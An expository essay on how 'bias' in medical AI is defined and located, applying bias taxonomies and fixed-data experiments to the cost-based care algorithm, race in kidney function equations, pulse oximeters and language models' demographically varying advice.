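
Research teams that agree bias has a source and affects someone can still disagree about what the source is and who is affected. If a model misses heart attacks more often in one group of patients than in another, one team may trace the gap to the hospital's records and another to the cut-off that turns the model's scores into diagnoses. One team may look only for harm to protected groups, while another looks for harm to any patient. Experiments could resolve some of these disagreements, but others are only about how broadly to define "bias".

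### Suresh and Guttag's types

Arias-Duart and colleagues sorted the biases they found in AI4HealthyAging, the Spanish project on age-related conditions, using categories from Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019). The framework describes six sources of harm that can arise when a model is built and used. A revised version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021), added learning bias as a seventh.

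| Type | Where the problem lies | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The world itself, even if the data describe it accurately | Doctors give women in pain fewer opioids and more antidepressants than men, and a model learns to do the same |
| Representation | Who is in the data | A model for predicting kidney injury learns from over 700,000 US veterans, more than 90% of them men |
| Measurement | The choice or recording of features and labels | Doctors miss some painful conditions more often in women, so "diagnosed" is a worse proxy for "ill" in women |
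| Aggregation | One model for groups that need different ones | HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, varies in complex ways between ethnic groups, but the model reads it the same way for everyone |
| Learning | Choices made in training | Developers shrink a model to fit a portable scanner, and it gets worse at recognising rare kinds of patient |
| Evaluation | The test data or the metric | Developers test a skin cancer model mostly on pale skin and overlook its mistakes on dark skin |
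| Deployment | How people use the model | Doctors use a model built to decide which X-rays to read first as if it could rule out disease |

The pain example comes from Arias-Duart and colleagues, and the veterans example comes from Nazer, Zatarah and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation*. The diagnosis and diabetes examples come from Suresh and Guttag. The last three examples are hypothetical, because Suresh and Guttag illustrate those types mainly with cases from outside medicine, such as face recognition and criminal sentencing.

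Different types of bias need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She improves it by adding records of more women who had heart attacks. Her colleague, whose hiring model rates women poorly, also adds data on more women, but his model doesn't improve. Its labels are ratings that people gave to past candidates, and more ratings of the same kind carry the same bias.

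They also write the process as a chain of functions. A sampling function *s* selects people from the population. Two measurement functions, *r* and *t*, turn those people's actual features and outcomes into recorded ones. Training produces the model *f*, a function *k* scores it on test data, and a function *h* turns its output into a decision. Collecting more records changes only *s*, so it can correct representation bias but not faulty labels, which come from *t*.

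Suresh and Guttag list seven types of bias, all of which are causes of harm, and say they call them biases mainly because other people already did. Someone can use the list without deciding whether the harm is wrong predictions, unequal results or injustice.

### Nine papers and five stages

Arias-Duart and colleagues compared how nine papers divide up the sources of bias, and matched each paper's terms to five stages in the life of an AI system:

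| Stage | Papers that include it | Some of their names for it |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | 5 | "Conception", "problem scope" |
| Data | 9 | "Data generation", "pre-processing", "development" |
| Building the model | 9 | "Algorithm", "in-processing", "validation" |
| Putting it to use | 9 | "User interaction", "post-processing", "access" |
| Monitoring it afterwards | 2 | "Monitoring", "post-deployment surveillance" |

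They conclude that there is broad agreement on the stages but not on the types of bias within them. Even the agreement on stages is looser than it appears in the table. "Post-processing", for example, usually means adjusting a finished model's outputs, such as by moving a cut-off, and Suresh and Guttag put that step before deployment. Few papers have a monitoring stage, but this may be partly because some cover the subject under other headings. Nazer and colleagues, for example, use the heading "model implementation" for their discussion of how models deteriorate after release.

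The stages also leave out society as a source of bias. Each stage is something that developers or hospitals do, whereas historical bias exists before a project starts. A paper can list historical bias under "data" because developers encounter it there, even though it originates in society.

One bias can fit several types because the types refer to different stages in a chain of causes, and a single problem can involve more than one stage. Suppose a model learns from pain-relief prescriptions that reflect the undertreatment of women. If the model is meant to predict what doctors will prescribe, the records are accurate and the undertreatment is a historical bias. If it is meant to estimate how much pain patients are in, the same records are a poor proxy and the problem is measurement bias. Nazer and colleagues classify a similar case, in which women receive fewer cholesterol-lowering drugs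 than men, as measurement bias, though it would fit historical bias equally well.

Arias-Duart and colleagues treat gender bias as historical because it is rooted in social norms, but say it could also be measurement bias if researchers infer gender from a subjective score. They describe what one paper calls institutional bias as a combination of historical and aggregation bias. Norz, Beeck and Ammenwerth (2026), in *Bias in Medical AI in Relation to Patient Empowerment and Digital Equity*, found the same overlap in 22 studies. They identified social bias in 21, algorithmic bias in 16, structural bias in 14 and design-related bias in 12, which means many studies must have involved several kinds.

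Even the term "algorithmic bias" doesn't always identify where the bias comes from. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses it as an umbrella term for aggregation, learning and evaluation bias. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski report that some authors use it when the model is the source of the bias, while others use it when an algorithm amplifies existing inequities. Panch and colleagues also use the second definition, which describes an effect that could come from the algorithm's data, its design or the way a hospital uses it.

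### Whether an algorithm can be biased

In June 2020, people on Twitter shared a blurry picture of Barack Obama that an AI model had sharpened into a white man with blue eyes. The model was PULSE, according to a recap in The Gradient. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the network had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. An angry argument followed, and his best-known opponent was the AI researcher Timnit Gebru.

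Stinson thinks the two sides disagreed partly because they meant different things by "algorithm". Calling an algorithm biased sounds absurd if the word means only mathematics, but a whole decision system, such as a police force's use of face recognition, can obviously be biased. She chooses a meaning between these two that is common in computer science, a set of rules for carrying out a specific task. Under this definition, the same rules can be harmless for one task and unfair for another.

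Her first example is from Toronto, where the use of alphabetical order delayed some children's schooling. She points out that correcting the data would have meant giving the children new surnames. This is a good reply to the claim that unfair results always come from faulty data, but a weaker one to LeCun, because he was talking about systems that learn from data, and alphabetical order involves no learning.

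Stinson gives a better example, k-means, a standard method for sorting data points into *k* clusters. It places *k* centres to minimise the total distance from the points to their nearest centres. Suppose a health service uses a simple version of this rule to place two clinics along a road. Fifty patients live at kilometre 0, another 50 at kilometre 10, and four at kilometre 20. The rule puts the clinics at kilometres 0 and 10. The total distance is 40 km, because the four remote patients each travel 10 km and the other patients don't have to travel.

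A different rule could minimise the average journey of whichever group is worse off, the four remote patients or the other 100. It would put the second clinic near kilometre 17, and both groups would then travel about 3.3 km on average. Both rules use the same correct addresses, so the change in who travels comes entirely from the rule. Whether the first rule is biased depends on the standard used to judge it, because the second makes patients travel nearly nine times as far in total.

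LeCun could correctly answer that the data matter too, since the original rule would put a clinic at kilometre 20 if 60 patients lived there. But this shows only that the result depends on both the rule and the data. Suresh and Guttag object to his comment for a different reason. They accept that data can be biased but complain that he treats data as fixed, when people decided whom to include and what to record.

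### Experiments that keep the data fixed

Researchers can find out how much the model contributes to bias by training different models on the same data. Lotfinia and colleagues did this in 2026 with the chest X-ray models whose false alarm rates differed by race. Each model had an image encoder, which turns an X-ray into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier, which turns those numbers into a score. They changed the encoder but fitted every classifier to the same X-rays. They set each model's cut-off to catch 80% of ill patients in a separate set of X-rays.

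Lotfinia and colleagues found that the gap in false alarms between race groups hardly changed with how the encoder was trained. Within a hospital, the groups with the most and fewest false alarms differed by a median of 9.2 per 100 X-rays without the finding when the models used publicly available encoders, 9.3 when they used an untrained encoder, and 9.6 when they used encoders that had learned from race-balanced X-rays. The median was 9.2 for encoders trained on radiologists' reports with words for race, sex and age removed, and 10.2 for encoders trained on reports with the patient's race, sex and age band added.

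The experiment is strong evidence that the choice of encoder isn't the main source of these gaps. The data for the classifiers and the gap both stayed the same, which is consistent with LeCun's view. But the type of classifier and the rule for the cut-off also stayed the same, and the gaps arose at the cut-off. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the source is the data or the use of one cut-off for everyone, and Lotfinia and colleagues didn't test other cut-offs.

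Other experiments with fixed data count against LeCun's claim more directly. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports six training runs of a speech model that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the chance events in training. How unequally the model treated different groups varied from run to run. The model served Black speakers worst at every level of compression tested, and their results varied 2.7 times as widely between runs as the uncertainty range from a single run would suggest. The data may explain why this group did worst, but the size of its disadvantage depended partly on chance.

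*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) goes further by removing the usual faults from the data, so that every group was equally common and group membership gave no clue to the right answer. Models still performed better on some groups than on others, and the size of the gap varied from model to model. Because some groups' examples may simply be harder, the researchers compared a model trained on all groups with models trained on one group at a time. In a test with four income groups, the model trained on all groups did worse on the poorest group than expected from this comparison. A system can therefore be biased without biased data, if "biased data" means unbalanced data.

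*Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (Forde, 2021) argues from medical imaging data that the metric developers use to choose between trained models can also change the outcome for demographic groups.

LeCun's remark also implies that the remedy is better training data. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested a realistic version of this with intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group. At one hospital, adding patients from any source improved accuracy for white and Black patients but reduced it for those recorded as "other". Increasing a group's share of the data didn't reliably help that group. The best results came from combining new data with recalibration,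 which adjusts a trained model's scores to match actual outcomes.

Experiments like these can show how much a gap shrinks when someone changes only the data, the training or the cut-off, but they can't always identify a single source. In the clinic example, the rule and the patients' addresses together cause the long journeys, and changing either could shorten them. The health service has good reason to blame the rule, because it can't move the patients. A hospital with bad labels and a sound training method has equally good reason to blame the data. Whether "the algorithm" includes the cut-off or the hospital's use of the model is only a choice of scope. Pfohl and colleagues choose a wide scope, holding that fairness depends on what happens when people use a model and isn't a property of the model itself.

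Finding the source of a bias doesn't establish who is to blame for it. Stinson treats these as separate questions, because knowing that a dataset is biased doesn't tell us whether the people who collected it were careless.

### Which patients count

Definitions of bias also differ in whose disadvantage they count. Koçak and colleagues include errors that may harm all patients or only some, and Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei include any individual or group that is worse off without justification. The 2026 review of ways to mitigate bias compares groups with different protected attributes, while Panch and colleagues count only cases where an existing inequity grows. The table applies these definitions to four hypothetical models, each of which makes systematic errors that harm the patients in the first column.

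| Who is worse off | Koçak and colleagues | Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei | Mitigation review | Panch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients equally | Biased | Not biased | Not biased | Not biased |
| Users of one make of implant | Biased | Biased if unjustified | Not biased | Not biased |
| Men, where women used to get worse care | Biased | Biased if unjustified | Biased | Not biased |
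| Black women, where they already got worse care | Biased | Biased if unjustified | Biased | Biased |

The second row resembles a finding from AI4HealthyAging. Most participants in its hearing loss study had cochlear implants, devices that restore some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve, from the same manufacturer. Arias-Duart and colleagues warn that the findings on quality of life and cognitive improvement may not apply to people with other implants. They call this equipment bias and class it as measurement bias, but it looks more like representation bias because the concern is that the data contain too few users of other makes.

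In the same study, researchers recorded participants' jobs using a standard list that had no category for homemakers. After they added one, 35% of the women and none of the men fell into it. Occupation matters in hearing research because some jobs, such as factory work, can be noisy. A model with no record of which participants were homemakers could therefore misjudge what had damaged a woman's hearing.

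Being a homemaker isn't usually a protected attribute either, but because everyone in the category was a woman, any resulting errors would show up in a comparison by sex. Definitions limited to protected groups could therefore cover the occupation list. They would cover the implants only if the make correlated with a protected attribute, for example if older patients tended to have a different make. Panch and colleagues' definition would cover the implants if poorer patients tended to have the neglected makes and the model worsened their care. A hospital could check either possibility from its records.

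Several of these definitions don't yet strictly apply to either case. Koçak and colleagues define bias in terms of predictions, and Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei define it in terms of an algorithm's outputs, but Arias-Duart and colleagues examined data collection and describe what might happen to a model trained on the data. Liu and colleagues' definition fits better because it covers every stage of development and doesn't require a protected attribute.

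Tests could show whether a model works worse with other implants, but whether to call that a bias or a limit on where the model is reliable is a choice of scope. Patients with other implants would get worse predictions either way, but the choice still has consequences because an audit that checks only protected attributes could miss the problem.

### Combinations of attributes and unnamed groups

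A model can appear fair by race and by sex and still fail people who belong to a particular combination of groups. Suppose it misses disease in 30% of Black women, 10% of Black men, 10% of white women and 30% of white men, with equal numbers of ill patients in each group. The miss rate is then 20% for women, men, Black patients and white patients, so comparing by race or by sex shows no gap.

Arias-Duart and colleagues found a possible problem of this kind in AI4HealthyAging's Alzheimer's study. Women were on average two years younger than men among both healthy participants and those with Alzheimer's, but four years younger among those with mild cognitive impairment. A model might therefore mistake normal age and sex differences for signs of disease.

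Few researchers look for such combinations. Norz and colleagues found that seven of their 22 studies considered two or more dimensions of disadvantage. One practical reason is that groups shrink quickly as researchers add attributes. Lotfinia and colleagues had 552 Hispanic patients in their test data, and dividing them by sex and four age bands would leave an average of 69 in each group. If 5% of a group that size had a particular finding, the miss rate would depend on three or four people.

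Computers can also search for groups that nobody has named. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) did this for a model that detects enlarged hearts on X-rays. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups the search found, and the gaps were larger than those between groups based on recorded attributes. The largest gap between one group and all other patients was 26 percentage points. Differences in how common the condition was may explain part of the range, but the study found that they didn't explain all of it.

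If bias requires a protected attribute, even a 26-point gap in such a group isn't bias unless its members turn out to share one. Under Koçak and colleagues' definition, systematic model errors that could harm the group are enough. The wider definition is more useful for finding patients at risk. The narrower one also has merit, because a computer that searches enough groups will find some with poor results by chance, and people who share only an odd-looking X-ray have no common history of worse treatment.

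### What clinical studies examine

In practice, researchers mostly examine a few attributes. Of the 467 clinical studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 261 (56%) considered race or ethnicity, 241 (52%) sex or gender, and 141 (30%) age. Socioeconomic status came next, followed by attributes such as skin tone, location and language. Religion and sexual orientation, both on Panch and colleagues' list, appeared in one paper each.

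Some studies, especially of cancer, treated the hospital or medical centre as an attribute. This goes beyond protected groups, and a researcher could treat the make of an implant the same way. Studies rarely tested for unfairness to individuals, although several definitions mention individuals. Liu and colleagues found that 93% of papers measured group fairness and 4% measured individual fairness.

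These figures are better evidence of what researchers can measure than of whom they think bias affects. Two-thirds of the studies used only public datasets, so they could examine only what someone else had recorded. Eight of them used a well-known heart disease dataset and considered only age and sex with it. Nazer and colleagues note that the national health databases of Canada and France don't record race or ethnicity, and that most datasets lack information on disability. A hospital that adopted Panch and colleagues' definition, which includes disability, might have to start recording patients' disabilities before it could look for that kind of bias.

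## Whether bias is an error or a wrong: four medical cases

A model that misdiagnoses poor patients more often than rich ones is both mistaken and unfair, so people can call it biased whether they define bias as error or as unfairness. The two definitions conflict when a system is accurate but harmful, or when a change that makes it fairer also makes it less accurate. In the four cases below, researchers measured in detail what a system did, but people can still disagree about whether it was biased.

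### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so an algorithm ranks patients by risk. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the study for data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

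Obermeyer and colleagues studied the records of 43,539 white patients and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical cost for the next year from one year's insurance claims, using diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

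| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the cut-off for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but Black patients with a given score were sicker. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also indicated worse health, which is useful confirmation because a count of diagnosed conditions partly depends on how often someone has seen a doctor.

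The two results are consistent because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including poverty, discrimination and mistrust of the health system.

To estimate how many Black patients had missed out, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, stopping when the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

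The simulation relied on knowing how ill patients turned out to be, which no algorithm knows in advance. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on three different labels, again without using race, and the change was smaller:

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
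| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Switching to a label that combined health with cost cut this excess to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

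### A faulty label or an unjust target

Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, classify the problem as label bias, which they say occurs when developers train AI on inconsistent labels that healthcare disparities may have influenced. Disparities certainly influenced these labels, but nobody has reported that the cost records were wrong, and insurers did spend less on Black patients. If there was an error, it was in using spending as a measure of need.

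Whether that was an error depends on what the algorithm was meant to predict. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, its stated goal was to predict complex health needs. By that standard its scores were systematically too low for Black patients, so it was biased if bias is defined as error. If the goal was to predict cost, the scores were accurate, and anyone who objects to the result has to object to the goal.

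Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable, since the programmes exist partly to save money. But they point out that such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and increase spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about money should therefore have preferred to predict avoidable cost. That change would have raised the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%, a little over half of the increase in the table. On this reading, much of the problem was a poor choice of means for saving money. The remaining rise, from 21.0% to 26.7%, comes from caring about illness rather than money.

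The other definitions also require someone to choose between cost and need. Under a difference definition, the gap is about 3% or 4% if the analyst compares costs at the same score, and 26% if she compares chronic conditions. Under an unfairness definition, the algorithm is biased unless saving money is a good enough reason to give sicker people less help. Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei, who require unequal benefits to be justified, rejected a similar excuse for showing job advertisements mostly to men. A neutral definition describes the situation most neatly, because the algorithm departs from the standard of need but not from the standard of cost. However, that definition doesn't help the hospital choose between them.

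The hospital's doctors could have overruled the algorithm, but they made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled in the programme. That share was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

### Kidney function with and without race

Doctors assess kidneys by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from blood creatinine, age and sex. A high creatinine level suggests the kidneys aren't clearing waste.

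Black adults have more creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) put the difference at 10.7%. To allow for this, the equation that US guidelines recommended until 2021 multiplied the estimated glomerular filtration rate (GFR) of Black patients by 1.159. Critics objected that race is a social category and that the multiplier treated it as a biological one. In 2021 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, which developed the equation, published a new version fitted without race. It tested both equations on 4,050 people with directly measured GFR, of whom 579 were Black.

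| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, without race, adding cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

The errors are in millilitres per minute for a standard body size, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded figures. Cystatin C is a blood protein that also builds up when kidneys fail.

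For Black participants, the 2021 creatinine equation was wrong by almost the same amount as the old one, but in the opposite direction. It was less accurate than the old equation for everyone else, and the gap in error between the groups more than doubled. If bias is defined as median error, or as a difference in median error between groups, then removing race made the equation more biased.

Another common measure of accuracy gives the opposite result. Under the old equation, 85.1% of estimates for Black participants were within 30% of the measured value, compared with 89.5% for other participants. Under the new one, the figures were 87.2% and 86.5%. The gap almost disappeared, mainly because accuracy fell for the larger group. Even people who agree that bias is a difference in accuracy can therefore use the same test data to support either side.

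### Who bears the error

The direction of the error also matters to patients. An estimate of kidney function that is too high can hide disease and delay treatment, while one that is too low can lead to a needless diagnosis or stop a doctor from prescribing a drug that is unsafe for people with weak kidneys. When the researchers applied the equations to a national survey, replacing the old creatinine equation with the new one raised the estimated share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3% and lowered the share among other adults from 11.7% to about 10.3%.

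The stakes are highest in transplantation. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney once their GFR falls to 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same creatinine, age and sex. If the old equation gives the white patient an estimate of 18, that patient qualifies. The Black patient's estimate is 18 × 1.159, or 20.9, so that patient can't start building up waiting time until their kidneys get worse.

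Most people would call this unfair, but whether it was also an error depends on his true GFR. The test of the equations provides little evidence about patients like him, because only 14 of its Black participants had a measured GFR below 30. Hsu and colleagues studied 1,248 people with chronic kidney disease, 458 of them Black. When they fitted their own creatinine equation with race included, they found no significant systematic error in either group. Without race, the equation underestimated Black participants' GFR by a median of 4.0. So the multiplier may have been roughly right for many Black patients with kidney disease and still have kept some of them off the waiting list for longer than white patients with identical blood tests.

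Hsu and colleagues tried to replace race with factors that might explain the difference in creatinine, such as height, lean body mass and the amount of creatinine in urine. None of these, alone or together, removed the error, but using cystatin C instead of creatinine did. Without any information about race, the median error was about 0.3 in both groups, and estimates for Black participants were about as accurate as those from the creatinine equation with race. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, also describes cystatin C as promising. Accuracy and equal treatment conflict much less when a laboratory can measure cystatin C as well as creatinine, so the conflict depends partly on which blood tests a health system is willing to pay for.

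Before cystatin C tests were common, health authorities chose different equations. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes how a US task force weighed six considerations, including agreement with measured GFR, the consequences for care and patient-centredness. The task force recommended the 2021 equation for every US laboratory. According to *CYSTATIN C*, the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine kept the 2009 equation without separate values for Black patients because Europe has proportionally fewer Black people.

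The European choice keeps the estimates accurate for most patients and leaves Black patients with an error of about 7. The American choice spreads the error across both groups. Both bodies could accept every number in the table and still choose differently, because defining bias as error lets them measure each group's error but doesn't settle how to divide it between the groups.

### Giving waiting time back

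The US transplant network barred equations that include race in July 2022. From January 2023, it also had hospitals restore waiting time that Black candidates had lost (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, 2024). By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. Khazanchi and colleagues linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and found no significant change for anyone else, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026). Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated With Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients* adds that the increase held for Black patients whether they joined the list before or after starting dialysis.

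Many patients received no correction. CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings were corrected in the year it examined. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital received extra waiting time, while 104 others lacked the laboratory records they needed. Patients needed old blood tests to prove that the equation had delayed them, so the remedy favoured people whose care was already well documented.

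Only candidates registered as Black or African American can apply for the correction. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, explains that no one else's estimate included the race multiplier. The correction is itself biased if bias means that an outcome changes when only a person's race changes, but not if bias means unfairness, because there is a good reason for the difference.

The argument has since moved to other uses of the equations. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for race-free estimates in decisions about medicines, where an estimate that is too low could also do harm by ruling out a useful drug. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. Responsibility is also disputed.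 According to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*, the United Network for Organ Sharing wants to be released from a proposed class action over longer waits. It argues that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated kidney function.

### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. The device uses the light that gets through to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the devices overstate blood oxygen more often in people with darker skin.

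Sjoding and colleagues measured the problem in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020). They compared oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, which would reassure many doctors, with oxygen levels in arterial blood drawn at about the same time. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the comparisons for Black patients and 3.6% of those for white patients. In a larger set of intensive care patients from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The study used patients' recorded race, which is only a rough guide to skin tone.

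These readings affect care because doctors base treatment decisions on cut-offs. Fawzy and colleagues found that such overestimates during the COVID-19 pandemic made doctors slower to recognise that Black and Hispanic patients were eligible for treatment. A model that uses oximeter readings to warn of deterioration would repeat the error, and testing the model against more oximeter readings wouldn't reveal the error. Liu and colleagues' glossary uses a pulse oximetry algorithm that is less accurate for darker skin as its example of AI bias.

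Of the four cases, this one fits an error definition most easily, because blood oxygen is a physical quantity that can be measured well from a blood sample. The difference definition applies just as clearly, since the error is more common in one group.

It takes more argument to show that the error is also a wrong. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition doesn't require intent, so it can apply even though the device only measures light passing through a finger and its makers probably didn't intend to harm Black patients. Skin colour is hardly a reasonable ground for giving someone less oxygen. Applying Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei's definition requires asking what else the hospital could have done. If no better device existed, using a flawed one might have been justified, because leaving patients unmonitored would have been worse for all of them. That justification is much weaker once doctors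 know about the flaw and can check doubtful readings with a blood sample. The error may be the same size before and after, so it can't by itself explain a change from "not unfair" to "unfair".

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test oximeters on more people, with a wider range of skin tones. A manufacturer could also correct the reading for pigment. Such a correction would resemble the race multiplier in the kidney equation but probably attract less criticism. Pigment is a physical cause of the oximeter's error, whereas race in the kidney equation is a proxy for causes that Hsu and colleagues couldn't fully identify.

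### Medical advice that changes with the patient's description

Language models can show bias even when nobody has established the right answer. Omar and colleagues, in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case had 32 versions with identical clinical details. One version didn't describe the patient's social background, and each of the other 31 assigned the patient to a different group, such as Black, homeless or high-income. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

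They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments roughly six to seven times as often as the clinical details warranted. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and often recommended only basic tests or none for those described as low- or middle-income.

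The method is older than medical language models. Panch and colleagues' test of changing a patient's recorded race or income works the same way. In a 2020 article, Kusner and Loftus suggest testing clinicians with two patient profiles that differ only in a name.

Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few parts of a person's social identity are as easy to change as a name. Suppose doctors write shorter notes about Black patients, and a model gives worse advice when the notes are short. Changing only the word "Black" to "white" would leave the notes just as short, so the test would not detect this bias.

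A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a single pair of different answers proves little. Omar and colleagues had enough answers to rule out chance as the explanation for their main findings. Under a difference definition, the models are therefore biased.

An error definition can sometimes apply even when the comparison doesn't include a true answer. If two patients are clinically identical and their group makes no difference to the treatment they need, there is only one correct decision about whether to order a scan. A model that recommends a scan for one and not the other must be wrong about one of them. The comparison doesn't show whether rich patients are getting too many scans or poor patients too few. To find out, researchers need a separate judgement of what each case requires. Omar and colleagues used physicians' judgements, as well as each model's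 answer to the version of the case with no social description.

The argument fails if the patient's group is medically relevant. Some inherited diseases are more common in some ethnic groups, and a homeless patient may have nowhere safe to recover, which could be a good reason to send him to urgent care. Defining bias as unfairness allows for such reasons. Under a neutral definition, the homeless patient's extra care and the rich patient's extra scan are both biases, though only the scan looks objectionable.

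Researchers have also changed details that don't mention a group. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues altered the style of patients' messages, for instance by adding typing errors or uncertain phrasing. This made the models more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. The models also made more mistakes about women than about men, even after the researchers removed explicit references to gender. The researchers needed clinicians' answers to count these mistakes, but wouldn't have needed them just to compare a model's responses to two versions of a message.

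### The verdicts compared

The table gives the most plausible verdict under each definition. The two kidney equations have separate rows because removing race changed the verdicts.

| System | Error definition | Difference definition | Unfairness definition | Neutral definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care-management algorithm | Biased about need, accurate about cost | Biased if the analyst compares illness, barely if she compares cost | Biased, unless saving money justifies the gap | Biased by the standard of need |
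| 2009 kidney equation, with race | Biased, mostly for Black patients | Biased | Biased if it delayed treatment without good reason | Biased by the standards of accuracy and of ignoring race |
| 2021 kidney equation, without race | Biased for both groups, in opposite directions | Larger gap in median error, smaller gap in large errors | Depends on whether the errors are fairly shared | Biased by the standard of accuracy, not by that of ignoring race |
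| Pulse oximeter | Biased | Biased | Biased if hospitals could avoid the harm | Biased by the standard of accuracy |
| Medical language models | Biased where the group is medically irrelevant | Biased | Biased where nothing justifies the change in advice | Biased by the standard of ignoring the group |

Every system in the table can count as biased under every definition, but the conditions for that verdict differ. Under an error definition, they mostly concern what the system was supposed to estimate, while under an unfairness definition they concern reasons and alternatives, which can't be learned by testing the system's outputs.

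### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Better evidence would settle some of these conditions. Hospitals use risk scores for care management because they assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that who benefits is a causal question. A trial that offered the programme to patients at random could answer it, and might show that neither the costliest patients nor the sickest gain the most. For the kidney equations, the missing evidence is how far each errs in Black and white patients with a GFR near 20. For language models, the missing evidence is whether a patient's group should affect treatment in a particular kind of case.

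Evidence alone wouldn't settle other disputes. If the trial showed that the programme saves the most money with one set of patients and prevents the most suffering with another, a hospital would still have to decide which matters more. Even with perfect measurements of GFR, a laboratory would have to decide whether a large error for a minority is worse than a smaller error for everyone. A language model that suggests cheaper tests to poor patients may spare them a bill they can't pay. People who agree that it suggests cheaper tests can still disagree about whether a doctor's first recommendation should take money into account.

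The same case often contains both kinds of dispute, and people may argue about values when they actually disagree about facts. A defender of the old kidney equation may believe that it gave accurate estimates for Black patients near the transplant cut-off, while a critic may believe that it overestimated their kidney function. Both could agree that nobody should wait longer for a transplant because of an inaccurate estimate. In that case, they need more measurements before they argue about justice.

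### An error first, and a wrong after further judgement

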